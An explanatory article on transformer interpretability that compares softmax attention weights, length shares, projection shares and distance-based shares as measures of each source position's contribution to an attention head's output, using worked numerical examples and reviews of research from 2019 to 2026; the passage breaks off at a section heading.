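# Measuring how much each source position contributes to an attention head's output: softmax weights or projection onto the output direction

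## How a head's output is built from its source positions

Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. At every position, each head sums vectors from that position and earlier ones, then adds the result to the model's running state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, often want to know how much each position contributed to a head's output. They have several measures for this, which all start from the same sum but can differ on which position contributed most.

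### Tokens, the residual stream and the head

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which the embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a block of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately. Each block adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the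 final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design of the head in the first transformer, which was built for machine translation. In the paper's base model, a residual-stream vector has 512 numbers, and each attention layer has eight heads that work with vectors of 64 numbers. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position.

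Take one position whose representation the head is updating: the query position. The positions it reads from are the source positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, these are the query position itself and everything before it. The head takes the dot product of the query with the key of each source position j and divides by the square root of the key's dimension (here 8), which gives a score sⱼ. The division has a practical purpose. If the components of both vectors are independent with variance 1, a dot product over 64 of them has variance 64, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push the next step into a region where training barely moves. That next step is the softmax:

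αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The result αⱼ is the softmax weight of source position j. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and keeps them from contributing to the head's output. When researchers say a head "attends to" a position, they mean the position has a large softmax weight.

Each softmax weight depends on every position's score because the weights share a denominator. For example, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the third score rises to 1.95, the weights become 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44. The first position's weight drops by more than a third even though its score hasn't changed.

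### From one output matrix to a sum over sources

The head multiplies each value vector by its softmax weight and adds up the results. The sum is a vector of 64 numbers, which must then be mapped into the 512-dimensional residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step for all heads at once, concatenating the eight heads' vectors into one of 512 numbers and multiplying it by a single 512 × 512 output matrix.

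In this single product, the first 64 rows of the output matrix multiply only the first head's numbers, the next 64 rows only the second head's, and so on, so the matrix splits into eight blocks, one per head. The layer's output is then the sum of eight vectors, one from each head, and each head adds its vector to the residual stream independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues point out that this sum is equivalent to the single large multiplication, which runs faster on hardware, while the version with separate heads is easier to reason about.

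Matrix multiplication also distributes over addition, so it makes no difference whether a head applies its block of the output matrix after summing the values or to each value beforehand. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to rewrite the head as a sum over source positions. With xⱼ for the vector that the head reads at position j, W_V for its value matrix and W_O for its block of the output matrix, each source has a written vector

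vⱼ = xⱼ W_V W_O

and the head output is

o = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Each term of the sum, uⱼ = αⱼvⱼ, is the weighted written vector that source position j adds to this head's output at this query position.

The sum also works for models with layer normalisation and biases. Most current models rescale each residual-stream vector before it enters a head (layer normalisation), and xⱼ then stands for the rescaled vector. Some models also add a constant vector, called a bias, to every value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues count the bias as part of the written vector. Because the softmax weights sum to one, the biases add the same fixed vector to the output whatever the individual weights are. An analyst could instead list that fixed vector as a separate term with no source position. The output would stay the same, but each source's share could change, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which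 convention they follow. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama and several other recent model families have no biases in their attention matrices, so the problem does not arise for them.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

In this sum, the query and key matrices determine the weights αⱼ, which set where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine the written vectors vⱼ, which are what it would write if it read there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. A source position's weight depends on which query position is reading from it, but its written vector is the same for all of them.

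Elhage and colleagues found a consequence of this in very small models with a single attention layer. Suppose a head helps the model continue "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In both cases it reads from "keep", and what it writes depends on "keep" alone. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The weights of their models contained many such errors.

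The sum o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ is exact when the softmax weights are fixed at the values the head computed on this particular text. The head is then a linear function of its sources, so if xⱼ changes by a small vector δ, the output changes by αⱼ δ W_V W_O, whatever the other positions contain. This no longer holds if the weights can change, because xⱼ also produces the key at position j. A change in xⱼ then alters the score sⱼ and, through the softmax, every weight in the row.

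Elhage and colleagues describe the fixed-weight view as a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice, recording all the softmax weights on the first run and using them on the second in place of the ones the model would compute. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs or layer normalisation, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

Fixing the softmax weights leaves out why they took those values, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later ends after a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method for tracing influence through a model held the softmax weights fixed, and for this prompt it showed a strong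 link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The link is real, but it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". It doesn't explain why the heads attended to that position rather than another.

To find out, Kamath and colleagues decomposed the scores. A score is linear in both the query position's vector and the source position's vector, so writing each vector as a sum of features (directions with a recognisable meaning) turns the score into a sum of products, one for each pair of features. In the heads that carried "Sally" forward, large terms came from a general search for names and from a narrower search for names of aunts and uncles. They then turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at the "Sally" token, only where it entered the scores, in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead.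 This is good evidence about where the weights come from, which studying the written vectors alone could not have provided.

Even so, explaining a position's score does not fully explain its weight, because the positions compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not automatically identify the effects that kept a head from attending to other positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the weight itself. Its method removes candidate signals one after another from the vectors that feed a head, recomputes the whole row of softmax weights each time, and stops when the weight under study falls below a threshold. A signal counts only to the extent that it raises a position's score relative to the competing positions. An earlier version of the method used a linear substitute for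 the softmax. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, that version's trace of Gemma-2 2B contained 688 components, compared with 87 for the new version. But Franco and colleagues also changed the definition of a candidate signal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the actual softmax.

### Three measures of contribution

The three measures of a source position's contribution take the softmax weights as given and divide the resulting output among the source positions. Each measure gives shares that sum to one.

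The softmax weight needs no further calculation:

softmax weight of j = αⱼ

The length share compares the sizes of the terms in the sum. Writing ‖u‖ for the length of a vector u,

length share of j = ‖uⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖uₖ‖

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the length ‖uⱼ‖ as a measure of contribution and used it without normalizing it. Dividing it by the sum of the lengths over all sources gives a share. Softmax weights are never negative, so ‖uⱼ‖ equals αⱼ‖vⱼ‖. The measure therefore depends on a source's weight and the length of its written vector, but not on that vector's direction.

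The projection share brings in direction. It uses the inner product ⟨uⱼ, o⟩, which one gets by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products:

projection share of j = ⟨uⱼ, o⟩ / ‖o‖²

The formula and its name come from *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026). Geometrically, it is the signed length of uⱼ's projection onto the line through o, divided by the length of o. The shares sum to one because the weighted written vectors sum to o, so their inner products with o sum to ⟨o, o⟩ = ‖o‖². A share is negative when the source's weighted vector points partly against o, and other shares can then exceed one to make up for it. A share is zero when the source's weighted vector is either zero or perpendicular to o.

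Cunningham and Muça Cirone also write the projection share as a product of three factors, with θⱼ for the angle between vⱼ and o:

projection share of j = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos θⱼ

If all written vectors of a head have the same length, the length share equals the softmax weight. If they all point the same way, the projection share equals the length share. All three measures are equal exactly when the written vectors have the same length and make the same angle with the output. The vectors can still point in different directions. For example, two sources with softmax weights of one half each and written vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) each get 50% on every measure.

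The same paper defines a second quantity that is easy to confuse with the projection share. The projection share is based on projecting each source's vector onto its own head's output, while this one uses the combined output of all heads in the layer. Its shares sum to one over all heads and positions together, so the shares within a single head can sum to almost anything, including a negative number if the head's output points against the combined output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the absolute value of this whole-layer share in their main experiments.

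### An example with three sources

Suppose a head reads from three source positions and writes vectors with two coordinates instead of hundreds. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight α | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Written vector v | (−0.2, 0.1) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Weighted written vector u | (−0.14, 0.07) | (0.20, 0.20) | (0.30, −0.10) |
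| Length of u | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.316 |
| Inner product of u with o | −0.0385 | 0.1060 | 0.0910 |
| **Softmax weight, as a share** | **70%** | 20% | 10% |
| **Length share** | 21% | 37% | **42%** |
| **Projection share** | −24% | **67%** | 57% |

The three weighted written vectors sum to the head output o = (0.36, 0.17), whose squared length is 0.36² + 0.17² = 0.1585. Dividing each inner product by this squared length gives the projection shares. The lengths of the weighted written vectors sum to 0.756, and dividing each length by that total gives the length shares.

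Source 1 has by far the largest softmax weight, at 70%, but its written vector is so short that it adds the smallest term to the sum. The same is often true of an attention sink, which is a position, commonly the first token, that receives a large weight whatever its content. Source 3 adds the longest term because, although it has only 10% of the weight, its written vector is about fourteen times as long as source 1's.

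Source 2 has the largest projection share because its term points closest to the direction of the output. The three terms' lengths sum to 0.756, but the output's length is only 0.398 because much of what the sources add cancels out. Source 3's term has a length of 0.316 and points about 44 degrees away from the output. Its component along the output is about 0.23, and its component at right angles, about 0.22, cancels against the sideways components of the other two terms. Source 2's term is shorter but only about 20 degrees off, so its component along the output is larger, at about 0.27. Source 1's term points more than 90 degrees away, so its share is negative.

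These figures are all correct, and they come from the same three weights and vectors. Source 1 received most of the head's weight, source 3 added the longest vector, and source 2 moved the output furthest in its final direction. Someone who cares only about the model's answer might measure along another direction, such as one that raises the logit of a particular token (a readout direction), and could get a fourth set of shares. One therefore has to decide what "contributed" should mean before asking how much a source position contributed, because further arithmetic on the same vectors can't settle which source contributed most.

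## The case for softmax weights

If a source position's contribution means how much the head reads from it, the softmax weights measure it directly. They are the proportions in which the head averages the value vectors. Because they are never negative and sum to one, an analyst can add them up over a phrase and report that, say, 30% of the head's average came from there, without having to interpret a negative share such as −24%. Calculating the weights requires neither the value vectors nor the output matrix, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which direction in the residual stream should count.

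The weights are also exact sensitivities. If they stay fixed, a change in source j's written vector moves the head output by αⱼ times that change. In the example with three sources, source 1 had a softmax weight of 0.70 and a projection share of −24%. Adding (1, 0) to its written vector would move the output by (0.7, 0). The same addition at source 3, which has the longest weighted written vector, would move it by only (0.1, 0). Source 1 writes little on this text, but the output is more sensitive to its written vector than to any other source's. Its weight also stays the same if another source's written vector changes, or if all of them shift by the same amount, while its projection share can change because the output has changed.

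*Semantic Gravity Wells*, a 2026 paper on why language models produce a word after an instruction not to use it, uses softmax weights in a typical modern way. It compares the attention on "Do not" with the attention on the forbidden word, averaged over heads, at the step where the model either produces the word or avoids it. Among the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both. On average, then, the heads attended to the instruction about equally in failures and successes, although an average over all heads could hide a difference in a few of them. The paper cautions that the weights are a "routing" signal and do not directly indicate how the model uses the information. A defender of the weights can accept this, because the weights measure routing.

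### When weights and projection shares agree

For some heads the choice of measure makes no difference. A source's softmax weight equals its projection share when

αⱼ = αⱼ⟨vⱼ, o⟩ / ‖o‖²

If αⱼ is not zero, dividing by it gives ⟨vⱼ, o⟩ = ‖o‖². So if the two measures agree at every source, all sources with non-zero weight have the same inner product with the output.

The converse also holds. Suppose that all these inner products equal some number c. Then

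‖o‖² = ⟨o, o⟩ = Σⱼ αⱼ⟨vⱼ, o⟩ = c Σⱼ αⱼ = c

and each projection share reduces to αⱼ. For any head with a non-zero output, the weights therefore equal the projection shares exactly when every source with non-zero weight has the same inner product ⟨vⱼ, o⟩.

For the projection shares to equal the weights, every written vector must extend equally far in the direction of the output. The components perpendicular to the output can be any size, and they cancel in the weighted sum. Take two sources with weights 1/3 and 2/3 and written vectors (1, 2) and (1, −1). The output is (1, 0), both inner products are 1, and the projection shares are 1/3 and 2/3, the same as the weights. The length shares are 44% and 56%, because the first vector is longer than the second. In the earlier example with three sources, the inner products were −0.055, 0.53 and 0.91, so the projection shares differed widely from the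 weights.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone say that people who read weights as contributions assume that all written vectors have about the same length and point in roughly the direction of the output. These assumptions are sufficient for softmax weights and projections to agree, but they are much stronger than necessary. If they held exactly, all written vectors would be identical, and the output would be the same whatever weights the head computed.

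In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the strong assumptions clearly fail. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the lengths of the written vectors and their angles to the output vary widely even among sources with the same softmax weight, especially at weights below 0.2. The cosine between the written vectors and the output averages only about 0.012. These findings alone don't rule out agreement between weights and contributions, because a longer vector could make up for a wider angle. In a linear fit, the weights explained 45% of the variance in contributions for sources after the first token, and 5.5% with the first token included.

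These percentages probably make the weights look worse than they are within a single head. The fit used shares of the whole layer's output and one slope for the entire model. Heads add different amounts to a layer's output, so even a head whose weights perfectly matched its own projection shares could lie off the common line. A second measurement avoids this problem by using each head's own output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone divided the projection share by the weight and found that the ratio rises almost linearly with the cosine, with a correlation of 0.949. If weights and shares agreed, the ratio would be 1 at every source whatever the cosine, so the two normally disagree in this model.

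### Whether heavily attended positions write similar vectors

Softmax weights could still be a useful measure if a weaker claim holds, that the positions with the largest weights push the output in roughly the same direction. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with one to seven billion parameters. They cut text from Wikipedia and the web to 1,024 tokens and examined every head at the final query position.

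For each head, they selected the N positions with the largest softmax weights and summed their weighted value vectors. They then measured how far every position's weighted value vector lies from that sum, and used these distances to compute recall and precision. Recall is the fraction of selected vectors that lie closer to the sum than the nearest unselected vector does. Precision is the fraction of selected vectors among all vectors no farther from the sum than the farthest selected one. As a control, they repeated the procedure with N positions picked at random.

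The most attended positions scored higher than random ones in all five models, most clearly for sets of fewer than 16 positions. The advantage was clear in recall but modest in precision, where it shrank as the sets grew because many unselected vectors also lay near the sum. Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that attention picks out a partly coherent region rather than a cleanly separated cluster.

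Some of the advantage comes from the test's design, because the sum includes the selected vectors. Suppose all the weighted vectors were perpendicular, so that no two positions had anything in common. A selected vector of length ℓ would then lie at a squared distance of ‖s‖² − ℓ² from the sum s, and an unselected one at ‖s‖² + ℓ². Any selected set would separate perfectly from the rest, and longer vectors would do so by a wider margin. Heavily attended positions tend to have longer weighted vectors because a larger weight multiplies them, and a random set does not match them in length.

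To avoid including a vector in its own target, Mudarisov and colleagues also compared each selected vector with the sum of only the other selected vectors. For small and moderate N, the selected vectors still pointed more in a common direction than the unselected ones. A stricter check based on distance mostly failed beyond the smallest sets. The similarity of direction is therefore real, though weaker than it appears from the main scores.

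The result has two more limits. It concerns value vectors before the output matrix maps them into the residual stream, which can change both their lengths and the angles between them. Including the attention sink in the selected set also weakens the pattern. The combined score then fell by roughly half across the models, and from about 0.6 to about 0.15 in Llama-3.2-1B at N = 16. Mudarisov and colleagues call it a category error to treat the most attended positions as one uniform group of relevant tokens. Their finding supports using weights to shortlist positions after setting the sink aside, but a position with twice the weight need not contribute twice as much.

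### Where researchers still use the weights

By 2020, researchers commonly analysed transformers through their attention weights, and Kobayashi and colleagues listed eight studies that used these weights alone to judge which inputs contribute. The practice continues in work on vision-language models, which process an image as a sequence of tokens alongside the text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) lists several current uses. Researchers crop or highlight the most attended region so that the model can process it again, and they discard the least attended image tokens to save computation. They also use particular heads to locate objects, or change the weights to reduce hallucinations. Cropping and locating objects depend on where the model attends, which the weights give without further calculation.

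But the raw weights are often high at the wrong positions. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on questions about an object whose position in the image was known. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. In seven of the models, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image.

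Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks have keys pointing in the same direction as the key of the text's own attention sink, so they edited that part of the keys and left the queries and values unchanged. After the edit, the share of cases in which the most attended image token fell on the object rose from 0% to 47% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0% to 72% in InternVL3.5-8B, but only from 0% to 16% in Pixtral-12B. The edit had little effect on accuracy, which changed by three points at most in these three models and in Qwen3-VL-4B. When Zhang and colleagues then let the models take a second, enlarged look at the most attended region whenever they became uncertain, accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points across the ten models. That gain comes from the whole procedure, including the enlargement, but it shows that the corrected weights are good enough to choose a useful crop.

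### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument against reading weights as explanations, *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), concerns an older kind of model. Jain and Wallace worked mainly with LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and update a running state. A single attention layer then averages the states after each word into one vector, which the model uses to make its prediction. Their tasks included judging whether a film review is positive and answering questions about a news story.

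In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show which words matter, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes without a given word. The agreement was weak. They then kept each trained model's hidden states and replaced its attention weights, first by shuffling them and later by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave almost the same prediction. They often found such weights, and concluded that attention should not be treated as an explanation.

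Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the replaced weights. No model had computed these weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, detached from the parameters that normally produce them. Such weights were also too easy to find. A binary classifier reduces its input to one number, and an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so many different weightings of the tokens give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

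Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests on LSTM classifiers that choose between two answers. In one test, they forced the model to weight all words equally. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, barely changed (for example, from 0.964 to 0.960), so these texts are not useful for testing whether attention explains anything. In predicting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

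They also trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first with weights as different as possible. This met their own objection because a trained model now produced the alternative weights. On all four remaining datasets, the second model predicted about as well as the original, while its weights differed substantially. To see whether those weights were equally informative, they tested them against other weights in a simpler model that looks at each word without its neighbours.

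| F1 of the simpler model | Equal weights | Its own learned weights | Weights from the original LSTM | Weights from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | **0.753** | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | **0.932** |
| Short review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | **0.824** | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | **0.905** | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original weights helped the simpler model and the alternative weights were much worse. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that anyone looking for the one true account of a prediction should take the existence of alternatives seriously.

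Both sides tested whether weights explain a prediction, not the narrower question of how much each source adds to the output of a transformer head. A prediction also depends on everything the model computes after the attention layer, so weights could give each source's exact share of that layer's output and still be a poor measure of its effect on the prediction. In an LSTM, the state at one word also contains information about neighbouring words, so a weight on that state does not apply to that word alone.

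### Different weights with the same output

Transformer heads have a related problem that can be shown without a search. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text is long enough, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same head output.

Suppose a head reads from n source positions and its value vectors have d numbers. At most d of the vectors it writes to the residual stream can be linearly independent, however large the stream is, because each comes from a value vector of size d. If n is larger than d, there are coefficients aⱼ, not all zero, for which Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ = 0, and adding a multiple of them to the softmax weights leaves the output unchanged. The new weights must still sum to one, so the coefficients must also sum to zero, and a solution is then guaranteed only when n is larger than d + 1. The new weights also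 can't be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so there is normally room for a small change in any direction, although there may be almost none when one position holds nearly all the weight.

For a head with 128-dimensional value vectors and 1,024 source positions, the weights can vary in at least 895 independent directions without changing the output. For example, suppose three sources have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so we can't tell from the output alone whether the head put most of its weight on the second source or only a fifth.

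This is a good reason not to claim that a prediction required one particular pattern of attention. The weights are still a correct record of what happened, because the head computed only one set and anyone can look it up. Projection share and length share have the same problem, because they also contain αⱼ and so can change while the output stays the same. In the tiny case, the second source's projection share is 20% with the first set of weights and 80% with the second, and its length share changes in the same way.

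The head also could not easily have produced most of the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative only if the head's own queries and keys could generate it. This restriction is severe because, if the keys stay fixed, the head can change its weights only by changing its query. When queries and value vectors both have d dimensions, matching the original output imposes d conditions on the query's d numbers, so in general no other query close to the original gives the same output.

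Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which uses a projection to remove the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. They tried it on BERT, an early transformer whose heads use vectors of 64 numbers. Effective attention equals the softmax weights on texts shorter than 64 tokens and differs from them on longer texts. The softmax weights in BERT's middle layers peak at the separator token, which marks the boundaries between passages, but this peak disappears in effective attention.

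The corrected values from effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction whose results are proportions. Effective attention can also fail to show which positions a head attended to, because it depends only on the written vectors and the output. If two heads have the same written vectors and output, they get identical values even when they attended to different positions. In the tiny case, the three sources get 0, 0.2 and 0.4 whichever set of weights the head used.

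## The case for counting the length of what is written

Even a source with a large softmax weight adds little to a head's output if its written vector is short, so Kobayashi and colleagues measured contribution by the length of the weighted written vector, ‖αⱼvⱼ‖.

Proponents of counting length answer the argument that softmax weights are exact sensitivities by distinguishing sensitivity from contribution. In a sum such as b = k₁a₁ + k₂a₂, the coefficient k₁ is the sensitivity of b to a₁, but a₁ adds k₁a₁ to the sum. The length has an equally exact meaning, since ‖αⱼvⱼ‖ is the distance the output moves if source j's written vector becomes zero while all softmax weights stay the same.

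The evidence dates from 2020 and comes from BERT and a small translation model. BERT reads a text in both directions at once and is tiny by current standards, so the numbers below may not describe current language models.

### The separator token in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through BERT-base and recorded the weights and written vectors in all 144 heads (12 layers of 12). Each sequence starts with a classification token, followed by two consecutive paragraphs with a separator token after each. The sequences average 122 tokens.

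Counting length can rank sources differently from the weights alone only if the written vectors differ in length. Their lengths had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.22 on average across heads, so a typical written vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the average for its head. The lengths of the vectors entering the heads varied less, with a coefficient of 0.12, so much of the variation comes from the value and output matrices, which stretch some directions more than others.

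Variation of this size matters because, for some tokens, the written vectors tend to be shorter where the weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and periods, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The heads that attended most to the separator tended to write the shortest vectors from it. The paper is inconsistent about which length it correlated with the weight. Its results table refers to the length of the written vector, while its appendix refers to the length after multiplication by the weight. A negative correlation would be more striking in the second case, since a larger weight by itself makes the product longer.

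In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to its function, and called this a "no-op". The weights alone could not establish this, because a head might also be copying something useful from the separator. The short vectors that heads write from the separator make the no-op explanation much more plausible. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something, but it can put its weight on a position from which it writes almost nothing. The same issue arises with first tokens in current language models.

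Length shares can hide a no-op, so detecting one requires the lengths themselves. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to the separator, whose vector has length 0.2 before weighting, and 5% to a word whose vector has length 2. The weighted lengths are 0.19 and 0.10, so the separator's length share is 66%. But the head's whole output is at most 0.29 long, compared with 2 if it had attended only to the word.

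Separators, commas and periods are all very frequent, so Kobayashi and colleagues also looked at word frequency. They ranked words from most to least frequent in a reconstruction of BERT's training data and compared the ranks with each token's average attention weight and the average length of its written vector over all heads. The rank correlation was 0.75 with length and 0.06 with weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28. Frequent words therefore contributed less mainly because their written vectors were shorter, and looking only at the weights would largely have missed this.

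### Word alignment in a translation model

The BERT results show that weights and lengths disagree. To test which is the better guide, Kobayashi and colleagues used word alignment, where human annotators have marked which word in a sentence corresponds to which word in its translation. They trained a German-to-English transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and four heads per layer. Its decoder produces the English sentence one word at a time, and some of the decoder's heads read from the German sentence. For each English word, they chose a German word in one of two ways. They either summed the weights over a layer's heads and took the word with the largest total, or added the weighted written vectors from those heads and took the word whose summed vector was longest.

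The alignment error rate compares the chosen word pairs, A, with the annotators' pairs. Annotators mark some pairs as sure (S) and a larger set, which includes the sure ones, as possible (P):

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The rate is 0% if every chosen pair is at least possible and no sure pair is missing, and 100% if no chosen pair matches.

At each step the decoder reads one English word and predicts the next, so either word could be the one to align. For example, when it reads "a" and predicts "student", earlier layers attend mostly to "ein" and later layers to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues scored both possibilities and averaged over five training runs.

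| Alignment error rate | Softmax weights | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Word being read, best layer | 29.8% | **25.0%** |
| Word being read, mean of layers | 68.5% | **60.4%** |
| Word being predicted, best layer | 47.7% | **41.4%** |
| Word being predicted, mean of layers | 68.4% | **62.9%** |

When measured by length, the best layer scored between two standard alignment programs on this task, fast_align (28.4%) and GIZA++ (21.0%). In a model with eight heads per layer, the best layer for the word being read improved from 38.7% to 26.3%.

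The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weight-based method. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to special tokens such as the end-of-sentence token, which often received a large weight but had a short written vector. When a method chose that token, they counted the English word as unaligned. Excluding the token when using weights would probably close part of the gap, and Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies did exclude it. The test also adds vectors across heads before measuring them, so it does not isolate the effect of length within one head.

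### Residual connections and normalisation

A head's output is only part of what reaches the next layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects to attention weights and the measures derived from them because other parts of a layer also affect how much each position contributes to the layer's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, had already extended the length measure to two of these parts, the residual connection and layer normalization.

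The residual connection is easy to include because it is one more term in the sum: the position's own earlier vector. Layer normalisation is harder. In BERT it comes after the addition, and it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum. Kobayashi and colleagues keep this standard deviation at the value the model computed. With y = Σⱼyⱼ for the sum, m for the mean of a vector's coordinates and s for their standard deviation,

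LN(y) = Σⱼ γ ⊙ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) + β

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The equation is exact for a given text, but a change to one source would also change s(y), just as it could change the softmax weights.

They then compared the length of what a position receives from other positions with the length of what it keeps of itself. In BERT-base, the share from other positions is 97.1% when measured by softmax weights alone and 85.2% when measured by lengths within the attention heads. Including the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and also including normalisation lowers it to 18.8%. A source that contributes half of a head's output may therefore account for only a small part of the position's new vector.

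The paper also gives a reason for caution about word frequency, because the results varied with model size. In BERT-base, positions with common words took in relatively more from their context than positions with rare words. The pattern was stronger in BERT-large but disappeared or reversed in the smaller BERT models.

Most current models apply normalisation before the heads, so the written vector already includes its effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) applied the length measure to two such models, GPT-2 and OPT, and to BERT-style models in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They also included the MLP, whose activation function is not linear, so its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for each term. To divide the output among the terms, they used integrated gradients, a technique that raises all terms together from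 zero to their actual values and credits each with its part of the accumulated change. The parts add up to the whole, but they depend on starting from zero. The MLPs changed which positions contributed most, but the residual connection and normalisation around them partly cancelled the change.

### Distance to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the 2021 decomposition but replaced vector length as the measure of contribution, for two reasons. First, the vectors in the sum point in widely different directions, especially in early layers, so their lengths leave out a lot of information. Second, a few coordinates have unusually large values, which can dominate the Euclidean length because it squares every coordinate.

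Their measure starts from a sum y = Σⱼtⱼ and takes the distance between each term and the sum, adding up the absolute differences over all coordinates:

dⱼ = ‖y − tⱼ‖₁

It subtracts this distance from the length of the sum, measured in the same way, and replaces negative results with zero:

pⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ)

Dividing each pⱼ by their total gives shares that sum to one. Ferrando and colleagues apply this method to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation, but it works for any sum of vectors. For the head with three sources, the output (0.36, 0.17) has a length of 0.53 on this measure.

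| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the output | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.53 minus the distance | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| **Distance share** | 0% | **63%** | 37% |
| Length share | 21% | 37% | **42%** |
| Projection share | −24% | **67%** | 57% |

Source 2 overtakes source 3, as it does with projection shares, because its vector points closer to the output's direction. In any coordinate where a term is no larger in magnitude than the output, ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ adds the term's absolute value if its sign matches the output's and subtracts it otherwise. The distance measure therefore also gives larger shares to terms that agree with the output, but it gives no negative shares and lowers the share of terms that overshoot.

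Ferrando and colleagues tested both measures by tracing contributions back to the input words, deleting the most important words and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used Euclidean length in both versions to isolate the effect of using distances. For BERT on short film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.300 with distances and 0.134 with lengths. Distances did better in all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets. Measuring distance by absolute differences instead usually improved the results further, with a drop of 0.317 in the same example. The experiments tested how well whole predictions can be traced back to words, so they are only indirect evidence about the shares within one head.

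### Cancellation and sums

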